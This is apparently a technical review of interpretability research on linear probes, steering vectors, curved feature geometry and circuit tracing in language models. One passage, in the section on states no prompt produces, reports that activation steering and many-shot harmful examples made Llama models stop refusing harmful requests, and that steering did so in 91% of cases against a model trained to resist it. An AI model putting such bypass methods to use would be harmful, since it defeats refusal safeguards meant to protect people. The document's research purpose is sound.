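A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong feature. OthelloGPT is the standard example. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes could recover the board from its activations and linear ones did poorly, which suggested a nonlinear representation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labelled each stone by whether it belonged to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached 99% accuracy, and adding the new directions to the activations controlled the model's moves. These results indicate that the model both forms the relabelled feature as a direction and uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same pattern in an eight-layer version, where accuracy for "mine" and "yours"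 rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

The gap has a simple algebraic explanation. Let $s$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $p$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A stone's colour is then $s \cdot p$, with +1 for black. If the model stores $s$ and $p$ along separate directions, no linear function of the activation gives their product. A linear probe could give the right colour on all of black's turns, but it would then give the opposite colour on white's turns. Empty squares have the same label under both labellings, which may be why the black-and-white probes still got more than 60% right.

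A failed linear probe counts against one way of labelling the inputs. The researcher can try others, but the best of twenty labellings will look better than it is, so it needs to be confirmed on fresh data. Relabelling also can't make every feature linear. For example, the days of the week are represented as a circle, which stays a circle however the days are labelled.

### A probe is not a steering vector

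A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of $d$ numbers, so it is easy to use one as the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement added to activations, while a probe is a function that takes in an activation and returns a number. The two change differently when the coordinates change.

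Suppose activations have two coordinates, a concept shifts them by $v = (1, 1)$, and later layers read the concept with weights $w = (1, 1)$. The concept then raises the reading by $w^\top v = 2$. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation and halving the later weights that multiply it leaves the model's computation unchanged. The shift becomes $(2, 1)$ and the weights become $(0.5, 1)$, so the reading still rises by $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. But the shift and the weights, which were identical, now have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If a researcher steers by adding the weights of a probe that matches the later layers, $(0.5, 1)$, the reading rises by $0.5^2 + 1^2 = 1.25$. In the old coordinates, this steering vector is $(0.25, 1)$, which points mostly along the second axis, although the concept shifts both axes equally.

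In general, if a matrix $A$ changes the coordinates to $h' = Ah$, then

$$v' = Av, \qquad w' = A^{-\top} w.$$

Yao and colleagues prove that no nontrivial rule for turning probes into steering vectors is consistent with every such change of coordinates. The researcher must choose an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, before converting a probe into a steering vector.

The difference also matters when erasing a concept. In the new coordinates, removing the probe's direction $(0.5, 1)$ from the concept's shift $(2, 1)$ leaves $(1.2, -0.6)$, which is 60% of the original length, so a newly trained probe would detect the concept again. Removing the shift's own direction leaves no difference between the class averages.

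How much this undermines existing work depends on which part of the model it studies. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector, and any invertible change to the queries can be undone by a matching change to the keys, so the angle between two keys has no fixed meaning. These changes don't affect the residual stream. Rotating the stream rotates probes and steering vectors together, so comparing their directions there is more reasonable. The two directions can still differ for a statistical reason. If a concept shifts two independent coordinates equally but the second has ten times the variance, the best probe gives the second a tenth of the first's weight.

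Yao and colleagues also object to a well-known experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who took the difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of prompts as a "refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues added this vector at its full length and, separately, rescaled it to length 1 and projected it out. Both interventions worked. The vector's length matters when adding it but not when erasing it, so the two results support using the same line to add and remove refusal, though they don't establish a natural strength for the concept along that line.

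### Different vectors can have the same effect

In the two-coordinate example, the shifts $(2, 1)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ all raise the reading by 2. If later layers use only that reading, no experiment on the outputs can show which shift the model itself uses to represent the concept.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For small steering strengths, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the logits by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each logit to each coordinate of the activation. If some nonzero $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. The proof covers only this linear approximation, and it assumes that one $v_0$ works for every prompt, although $J$ differs from prompt to prompt.

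In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, such as formality and politeness, adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector hardly changed the scores that automatic classifiers gave the text. With ten random directions per trait, the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the study's 0.2 cutoff for a negligible difference.

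The logits do not support such a strong conclusion. When the extra direction was as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's logits about as far as steering did. The distances were 41 and 44 for formality, and 118 and 113 for truthfulness. So these directions did affect the output, in ways the classifiers didn't detect. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the extra direction changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did (0.67 to 0.73 times as much in Qwen). But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 from geometry alone.

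For sentiment in Llama, the difference of means and the direction of greatest variance in the activations pointed partly opposite ways (cosine −0.54) but produced similar scores. A linear model would predict partly opposite effects, so perhaps neither vector changed the scores much.

The weaker conclusion, that many directions can pass the same coarse test, still stands. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave distinct steering vectors that worked about equally well. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction has an effect, but not that it is the only direction that does. The components that a test misses may matter for other behaviours, or when someone adds several vectors at once.

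### The causal inner product

If converting a probe into a steering vector requires an inner product, which one should a researcher choose? Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, offer an answer for the last layer. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the final vector for a context $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector of a word $y$. The model's probabilities are then

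$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big).$$

A concept such as male-to-female has two directions in this setting. The first, $\bar\gamma$, is the direction in the space of words shared by "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and similar pairs. Park and colleagues prove that it works as a probe, because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are proportional to $\lambda(x)^\top \bar\gamma$. The second, $\bar\lambda$, is the direction in the space of contexts shared by pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding $\bar\lambda$ to $\lambda(x)$ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing, for example, the odds of a French word over its English translation.

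To connect the two, Park and colleagues look for an inner product that makes independent concepts orthogonal. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely of the other, as gender and language can. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept tells us nothing about its value on the other. One inner product that fits, and the steering vector that follows from it, are

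$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \bar\gamma', \qquad \bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \bar\gamma,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The assumption leaves $d$ numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for convenience.

For 26 of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 7B, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five. In a related test, the same vector did not change the model's choice between "King" and "king".

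Most pairs of concepts were also nearly orthogonal, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in LLaMA-2 7B's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096} \approx \pm 0.016$. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) raised this objection to later work on categories and hierarchies of concepts. It showed that a random, untrained unembedding matrix produces the same geometry once whitened (rescaled so that its covariance is the identity). Lee and colleagues apply the objection to the original 27 concepts too. The pairs that were not orthogonal are more informative, because verb forms clustered together, as did languages, and random vectors wouldn't group by type in this way. The steering results also don't depend on orthogonality alone.

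### Which layer to test

The theorems cover only the last layer because the logits are a linear function of the activation only at that layer. Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that next-token training and gradient descent together favour linear representations, but its model has the same form, so this argument also concerns the last layer.

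In experiments, probing and steering mostly work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues survey studies that found this for sentiment, toxicity and political leaning. For a group of traits including sycophancy and truthfulness, the best layer in a 28-layer model was the 15th. Lee and colleagues regard the mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem. Part of the explanation is probably that the theory is about choosing the next word, while sentiment or political leaning affects many later words. Steering in the middle layers lets later layers turn the concept into suitable words.

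The best layer should then be later when the behaviour is a one-word answer, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that it was. The paper measures linear accessibility, or $A_{\text{lin}}$, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. $A_{\text{lin}}$ at a layer is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the right token, and computing it requires no training.

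In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero at layers 0 to 15 for all five families of questions, including arithmetic and geography, and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed the same pattern. At layer 22, a vector for "Paris" made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but at layer 13 it had no effect. A trained probe classified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

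Billa then compared 24 simpler concepts, each with two possible answers, across five models from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-8B. The rank correlation between a concept's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the largest change that steering made to the answer's probability was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with no accessibility and no steering effect. Among concepts with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in Llama-8B and two Qwen models. Some predictions were also clearly wrong. For geography in Gemma, steering at the recommended layer had 0.1% of the effect it had at the best layer. Gender had an $A_{\text{lin}}$ of 0.5, but steering raised the probability of "she" by just 0.012. Billa attributes this to a high starting probability, but that was about 0.4, so it could have risen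 much further.

A low $A_{\text{lin}}$ also doesn't rule out other kinds of steering. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task. Some of them worked at layers where the logit lens could not read the answer, and in 93% of these cases a version of the lens with a learned correction for each layer couldn't either. A small nonlinear probe was tried on ten cases and failed on five. A function vector could work without the answer being readable if it carries an instruction that later layers still have to follow. $A_{\text{lin}}$ measures whether the answer is already in a form that the output can use, so it is a sensible first check for steering towards a particular word but a poor one for steering towards a task.

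### When linear relations form

Whether a concept becomes linear in the first place seems to depend partly on the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". A relation like "plays the instrument" takes a different subject to a different object each time, so they looked for a linear map and not a single direction:

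$$o \approx W s + b,$$

where $s$ is the subject's activation in a middle layer and $o$ is the final activation that produces the answer. They estimated $W$ and $b$ from the model's own derivatives on eight examples per relation. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the model gave another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar. This score, which they call causality, is a test of use.

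Across the relations, causality correlated more strongly with how often subject and object appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with how often subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) appeared at all. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training at which a relation passed the threshold made little difference.

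Accurate recall and linear representation usually went together, but not always. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear map redirected its answer only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. Earlier in training, the gap was reversed for countries and their foods, with the map redirecting the answer 65% of the time and the model answering correctly 42% of the time. The constellation result shows that a model can recall facts for which this method finds no good linear map.

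All of this evidence is correlational. Facts that often appear together may also be simpler or come with more varied wording, and Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data to separate these explanations. Researchers could test the effect of co-occurrence directly by training two models on text that differs only in how often certain pairs co-occur, then comparing the models' linear maps.

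## Where linearity breaks: dose, context and shape

A direction can pass every test in the previous section and still fail when a researcher pushes harder along it, uses it on other prompts, or applies it to a concept with more than two values. The linear approximation that the previous section used for the logits helps to explain all three failures. For an activation $h$, a steering vector $v$, a dose $\alpha$ and a behavioural observable $B$,

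$$B(h + \alpha v) - B(h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla B(h)^\top v.$$

The gradient $\nabla B(h)$ replaces the Jacobian matrix $J$, which covers all the logits at once. The formula predicts that doubling the dose doubles the effect. The effect also depends on context, because the gradient depends on $h$, which varies between prompts. Using one $v$ everywhere assumes that the same displacement is right from every starting point, which is false if the concept's values lie on a curve.

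### Plotting effect against dose

The approximation leaves out higher-order terms, starting with $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 v^\top H v$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $B$. Doubling the dose quadruples this term, so a smooth response looks linear at small enough doses and may stop doing so at larger ones. To find where, a researcher can steer at several doses and compare each result with a straight line based on the smallest. In this invented series, $B$ is a logit difference:

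| Dose | Measured change | Linear prediction | Measured as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 100% |
| 2 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 100% |
| 4 | +1.1 | +1.6 | 69% |
| 8 | −0.3 | +3.2 | Wrong sign |

With a tolerance of 10%, the linear range includes dose 2 and ends before dose 4. Testing doses of 2.5 and 3 would locate the end more precisely. Dose 4 is outside the linear range but has the largest effect, so it may be the best choice for someone who only wants to steer the model. At dose 8 the vector has the opposite effect. A least-squares line through these four points and the unsteered one has a slope of −0.05, so reporting only that slope would make an effective vector look useless.

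Negative doses give another check on linearity. Adding the changes at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ cancels the first-order term, so the sum should be close to zero if the response is linear. Activations also grow much longer with depth (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*), so doses at different layers need a common unit, such as the length of $\alpha v$ divided by the length of $h$.

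The shape of the plot also depends on which quantity is measured. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) develops a theory in which the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as the dose grows, while the probabilities of other concepts can follow different patterns. A linear change in a logit difference also produces an S-shaped curve in probability, so flattening near 1 does not indicate that linearity has failed.

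*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect of steering on longer outputs. The steered model writes a text, the unsteered model reads it, and the experimenter scores how far the resulting activations lie along the concept's vector, so the score depends on the text and not on the added vector itself. At a dose of 0.3, steering moved the score in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model and 36 of 53 in a 7-billion-parameter one. In a related test, which used the vector of a broad concept on texts about a narrower one, the score no longer followed the direction of steering at doses of 1.3 and above.

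### Flat regions and sharp edges

The invented series responds to even the smallest dose, but real responses often start flat. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's, both taken at the last token after the first layer. Along the way, they measured how far the model's final activation had moved, as a share of the whole distance. A linear response would plot as a diagonal line.

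One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma.

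Inside a stable region the gradient is close to zero, so the first-order approximation underestimates the effect of a larger dose. A direction can therefore affect the model's output even if a small dose does not change it.

One possible explanation is error correction. A network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress the false readings that features cause in one another without suppressing the features themselves. If the model does this, it should respond more strongly to a push along one feature than to an equal push along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

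They rotated activations at layer 2 towards a candidate direction, keeping their length constant, until the activation at the second-to-last layer had changed by more than a threshold. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two components of a push that just reaches the threshold, each divided by the push that the direction needs on its own. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the curve

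$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

When $p = 2$, the points lie on a circle and mixtures work as well as pure directions, while a larger $p$ means that mixtures need a bigger push. The median $p$ was 2.30 for differences of means for concepts such as gender and wealth, and 2.19 for frequently active SAE features, compared with 1.97 to 2.02 for three kinds of control direction. For differences of means, $p$ also averaged above 2 in five other models and at other layers.

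The gap between 2 and 2.3 makes little difference to the size of the push. In an even mixture $x = y$, so the length of the push is $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$, which is 1.05 when $p = 2.3$, or 5% longer than when $p = 2$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true value of $p$ is higher, because differences of means only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

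The paper also discusses other explanations. The plateaus might reflect a general robustness unrelated to superposition, or a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the region where ordinary ones lie. And $p$ can't identify features by itself, since in preliminary experiments some directions with a high $p$ did not otherwise behave like features.

### Do small errors shrink or grow?

Jing and colleagues found what looks like the opposite of a plateau. They added random noise to the output of one layer in LLaMA-2-7B and tracked the relative error (the size of the change in the activation divided by the activation's length) through the later layers. With 0.01% noise, the error grew with depth wherever they added the noise. With 1% noise, the error also grew if they added the noise to an early layer, but it generally shrank if they added it to a middle or late one.

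They suggest that tiny noise keeps the network in its linear range, where each layer multiplies the error by its Jacobian and the error builds up. Larger noise would trigger nonlinear parts of the network, such as normalisation and the softmax in attention, which move the activation back towards what it would have been without the noise. They consider this the most plausible mechanism but did not test it separately.

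These findings are mostly compatible with plateaus, because the two kinds of experiment use different baselines. On a plateau, the output changes little compared with the effect of a large push or a different prompt. In the noise experiment, an error counts as growing if it ends up larger than it began. An error that starts at 0.01% and grows twentyfold reaches only 0.2%, which would look flat on a plot like Janiak and colleagues'. The doses also differ widely, since noise of 1% rotates an activation by about 0.6 degrees, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered text with rotations of 20 to 30 degrees.

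If networks corrected errors of every size, the smallest ones should shrink too. Rounding may partly explain why they grew instead. Jing and colleagues ran their pruning experiments with 16-bit numbers, which can be off by about 0.05%, five times the smallest noise. If the noise experiments used the same format, rounding differences could have added error at every layer. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between growth and shrinkage rules out numerical artefacts, but the effect of rounding would also fade smoothly as the noise got larger.

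A direct test would run one model in 32-bit arithmetic and perturb its activations at a single layer, along both random and feature directions, with doses from 0.01% to 100% of the activation's length. On a log-log plot of response against dose, a proportional response is a line with slope 1, so the plot would show both the linear range and the jump.

### States that no prompt produces

Even within the linear range, steering may put the model into a state it would never reach on ordinary text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a strict version of this. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce only countably many activations in a continuous space. If the model's initial weights were drawn at random, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals one produced by a prompt is zero. The proof covers random vectors and differences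 of means. An adversary can build a vector that matches a prompt's activation exactly, but at the next token the steered run almost surely diverges from the run on that prompt.

This result is less damaging to steering experiments than it sounds. Even adding a billionth of a steering vector produces an activation that no prompt can match exactly, but nobody would expect such a small change to make the model behave strangely. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers and ignores the rounding that computers do. How close the steered activation comes to ordinary ones matters more for a test of linearity, and Mishra and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

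They did measure some distances in three models with up to about a billion parameters. At each position in a prompt, they tried every token in the vocabulary and looked for one that produced the recorded activation. For unsteered activations, this search recovered the prompt. For steered activations, it found no match even at the first token, and the nearest candidate was usually the original token. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them near those of another. But the search covered only prompts of the same length.

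In a second experiment, Mishra and colleagues used longer prompts, which put examples of a model answering harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples, so the two methods produced similar behaviour through different internal states.

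Steering can also succeed where changing the text fails. In a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to withstand attacks on its activations, making the reply begin with "Here" never got past the model's refusals, but steering did in 91% of cases. Steering results would be more useful if they included the distance from the steered activations to the nearest ordinary ones, compared with the usual distance between ordinary ones.

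### Inputs that move the wrong way

The average effect of a steering vector can hide inputs on which it backfires. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of two-choice questions. They used seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers. They called the slope steerability and computed it for each question and each set.

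Every set had some questions with a negative slope, where the vector favoured the opposite of the intended answer. In several sets, nearly half the questions had a negative slope. A vector that merely favoured answer "A" would do equally badly, because "A" was the intended answer on only half the questions.

Tan and colleagues found evidence of this kind of bias. Although they had randomised which letter stood for the intended answer before computing the vectors, steering often worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between sets. In sets of yes/no statements, how well steering worked also depended on whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No". These two factors explained much of the variation between questions in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others. Splitting the results by every arbitrary property of the format is a way to check for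 such bias.

Steering was somewhat weaker on average when the prompts changed. Tan and colleagues computed steering vectors under one set of instructions and used them under others, for example when the user asked for less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original instructions tended to work under the new ones, especially in Llama. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a practical limitation, because people mostly want to steer a model where it does not already behave as they wish.

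Braun found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the question set. This happened with all seven ways of writing the training prompts, on 29% to 43% of questions. Sets that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others.

Braun found that steering works better when the differences within pairs point the same way. Comparing the length of the steering vector with the lengths of the differences gives a quick check, because differences that point in various directions partly cancel out when averaged and leave a short vector. In the most steerable sets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the vector, which implies an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.5. In the least steerable sets, they were more than four times as long, which implies a cosine below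 0.25. The lengths of the differences varied about equally in both kinds of set, so the problem was mainly their direction.

Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple for many behaviours. The data fit this conclusion, but they are correlational and allow other explanations. Tan and colleagues suggest that a set of questions might mix several behaviours, each with its own direction, or that its questions might be poor examples of the intended behaviour.

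It is also hard to show that a behaviour has no direction. For a dataset that was hard to steer, Braun found other linear projections that completely separated the two classes of training activations. But 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each are linearly separable under almost any labelling, so only held-out data could show whether these projections reflect a real difference between the classes.

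### Meanings that change during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes/no questions. At first the probes relied partly on which answer the prompt called for, so their readings flipped when the prompt declared an "opposite day" and showed the model giving false answers. The team therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data to get a direction for truth that didn't depend on such prompts.

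This direction also flipped when Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious and another in which it makes mystical claims about chakras. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The flip also occurred when Gemma had written its own side of the conversation. In a staged debate, the scores swung each time the model switched sides. Stories that were clearly fiction changed the scores much less, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little change.

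Gemma's answers changed along with the readings. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. So the direction may have kept a stable meaning slightly different from "true", such as "what the character I am playing would assert". In that case relabelling could restore a fixed direction, as it did for the stones in OthelloGPT. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, which could be tested with a probe that uses the role's answers as labels across many conversations.

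The steering test used a separate direction, fitted at the token before the answer. With no earlier conversation, pushing along it made "yes" more likely. The same push made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation, but still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation. The readings had flipped in both conversations, so a flipped reading doesn't reliably predict whether steering will reverse. Using a direction in long conversations therefore requires testing reading and steering separately at several points. Too few conversations have been studied to say how often either one changes.

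### Circles, helices, curves and onions

Lee and colleagues list circles for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and spirals for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. These shapes are counterexamples to the claim that every feature has one dimension. Whether they also refute linearity depends on what can be extracted from them with a linear function.

Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. The days then have a linear representation in two dimensions, although no single direction gives the day's number from 1 to 7. A linear function can read both coordinates of the circle, and a probe with one direction per day can identify the day, because each direction gives a reading of 1 on its own day and at most 0.62 on any other.

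Steering with one fixed vector fails on this circle. The vector that turns Monday into Tuesday would move Thursday slightly back towards Wednesday. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, which is a linear operation on the plane but not the addition of a vector.

A helix combines a line with a circle. If numbers lay on a helix that turned once every ten steps, position along the axis would give the size and position around the circle would give the last digit. A linear function could recover both. But adding a vector along the axis would increase the size without changing the last digit, so the two would no longer agree.

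In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a less regular curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continues text with lines of a fixed width, it encodes the number of characters already in the current line along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Attention heads twist this curve to estimate how much room is left, and a linear boundary then separates cases where the next word fits from those where it doesn't. This again refutes the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but not the claim that they are linear.

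"Onion" features are a more serious counterexample. Csordás and colleagues found them in 2024 in small gated recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one token at a time. The networks, which they had trained to repeat a sequence, stored tokens from different positions along the same directions but at different magnitudes, like the layers of an onion.

Let a one-dimensional activation $h = s_1 + 0.1\,s_2$ store two values, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each +1 or −1. Its four possible values are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. A threshold at zero reads $s_1$, but $s_2$ alternates along the line (−1, +1, −1, +1), so no single threshold can read it. Reading $s_2$ requires finding $s_1$ first and subtracting it. This refutes the claim that a linear function can read every feature. Steering $s_2$ still works, because adding 0.2 changes it from −1 to +1 whatever $s_1$ is. Adding 2 would change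 $s_1$ instead, so the dose determines which feature changes.

Csordás and colleagues found linear representations in larger networks of the same type, and Lee and colleagues list no onion features in transformers. So far, onion features are a counterexample to the strong version of linearity, but not evidence of a common problem in language models.

### Steering along the curve

If values lie on a curve, a steering method could follow it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares this with straight-line steering on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Both methods moved the activation in 50 steps from the average for one value to the average for another. The model's answer passed smoothly through the days in between when steering followed the fitted curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours when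 it followed the straight line.

This happens because, when the days are evenly spaced around a circle, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes within 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day lies. But both paths end at the same point, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer the curve if the aim is only to change Tuesday to Friday. The curve's advantage is that it reaches the days in between.

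*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for predictions about numbers. The experiment steered a model's predicted distribution between means of 300 and 700. The intended distribution had a standard deviation of 100, and steering along the curve kept the model's predictions much closer to that shape than steering along the straight line did.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) used artificial data to vary the curvature directly. The advantage of curved over linear steering increased with both curvature and dose, and at high curvature the curved method deviated a third as far as the linear one. But the experiment measured deviation in the transformed space where the curved method operates, which may favour that method.

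The effect of dose is what we would expect if concepts are curved. A step of 0.2 along the tangent to a circle of radius 1 ends only 2% outside the circle, while a step of 1 ends 41% outside. A fixed vector can therefore work well for small changes even when the concept is curved.

A curve has more adjustable parameters than a line, so it will fit the training values better even if the model doesn't use the curve. The fairest way to compare them is to leave some values out of the fit. For example, a curve fitted without April predicts better than a straight line from March to May if it makes the model answer "April" at the right point between the two months and the line doesn't.

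## Testing whether a behaviour can be traced to particular components

Researchers usually test locality by changing part of the model and checking whether the behaviour changes too. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small is a good worked example because Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced it head by head in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and also reported where their account failed.

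### The task and its corrupted partner

A simple algorithm can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It finds the names, drops the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

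Each sentence has a corrupted partner with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so there is no right answer. A head's output on this sentence can still encode that a name comes next, but not which name.

### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues' method, path patching, starts at the output and works backwards:

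1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every attention head.
2. Run the original sentence again, replacing one head's output with its value on the corrupted sentence. Hold all other heads at their original values, so that the change reaches the logits only directly or through MLPs.
3. Measure how far the logit difference falls, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs. Do this for every head.
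4. Take the heads with the largest effects and search one stage earlier, for heads that change the input to these ones.
5. Check by other means that each group does what it seems to do.

The first search found three heads, called name movers, that sharply lowered the logit difference when replaced. They attend mostly to the right name and copy it. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

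Further searches produced a circuit of 26 heads, out of 144 in the model:

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use the previous token heads' output to supply the same information by another route |
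| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this information to the final "to" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The S-inhibition heads provide the best evidence for locality. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these four heads with their output on altered sentences. Reversing the information about where the repeated name first appeared changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Also reversing the information about which name was repeated changed it to −3.16, so the logit for "John" now exceeded the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had originally fallen short. The rest of the model was still processing the original sentence, so little of the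 decisive information can have bypassed these heads.

The circuit leaves out the MLPs, which stayed in place throughout. Removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the layers after the first together left the model unable to do the task. So the claim is that 26 heads account for most of what the attention heads contribute to the task.

### Why one direction of patching is not enough

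Wang and colleagues' path patching ran in one direction, from the corrupted sentence into the original. Let $a$ be the original sentence, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the logit difference on $a$ when the components $M$ take the values they have on $a'$. In a simplified version of the notation in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), the effects of the two directions are

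$$\text{removal} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{restoration} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

Removal tests whether the model needs $M$, as does ablation with zeros or averages, and restoration tests whether $M$ is enough.

Restoration can't prove locality because an activation carries the results of earlier computation. A name mover's output on the original sentence contains "Mary", so copying it into the corrupted run can restore the answer no matter how many components helped choose that name. In the extreme case, copying the residual stream at the final token after the last layer always restores the answer but doesn't narrow down where the model computed that answer.

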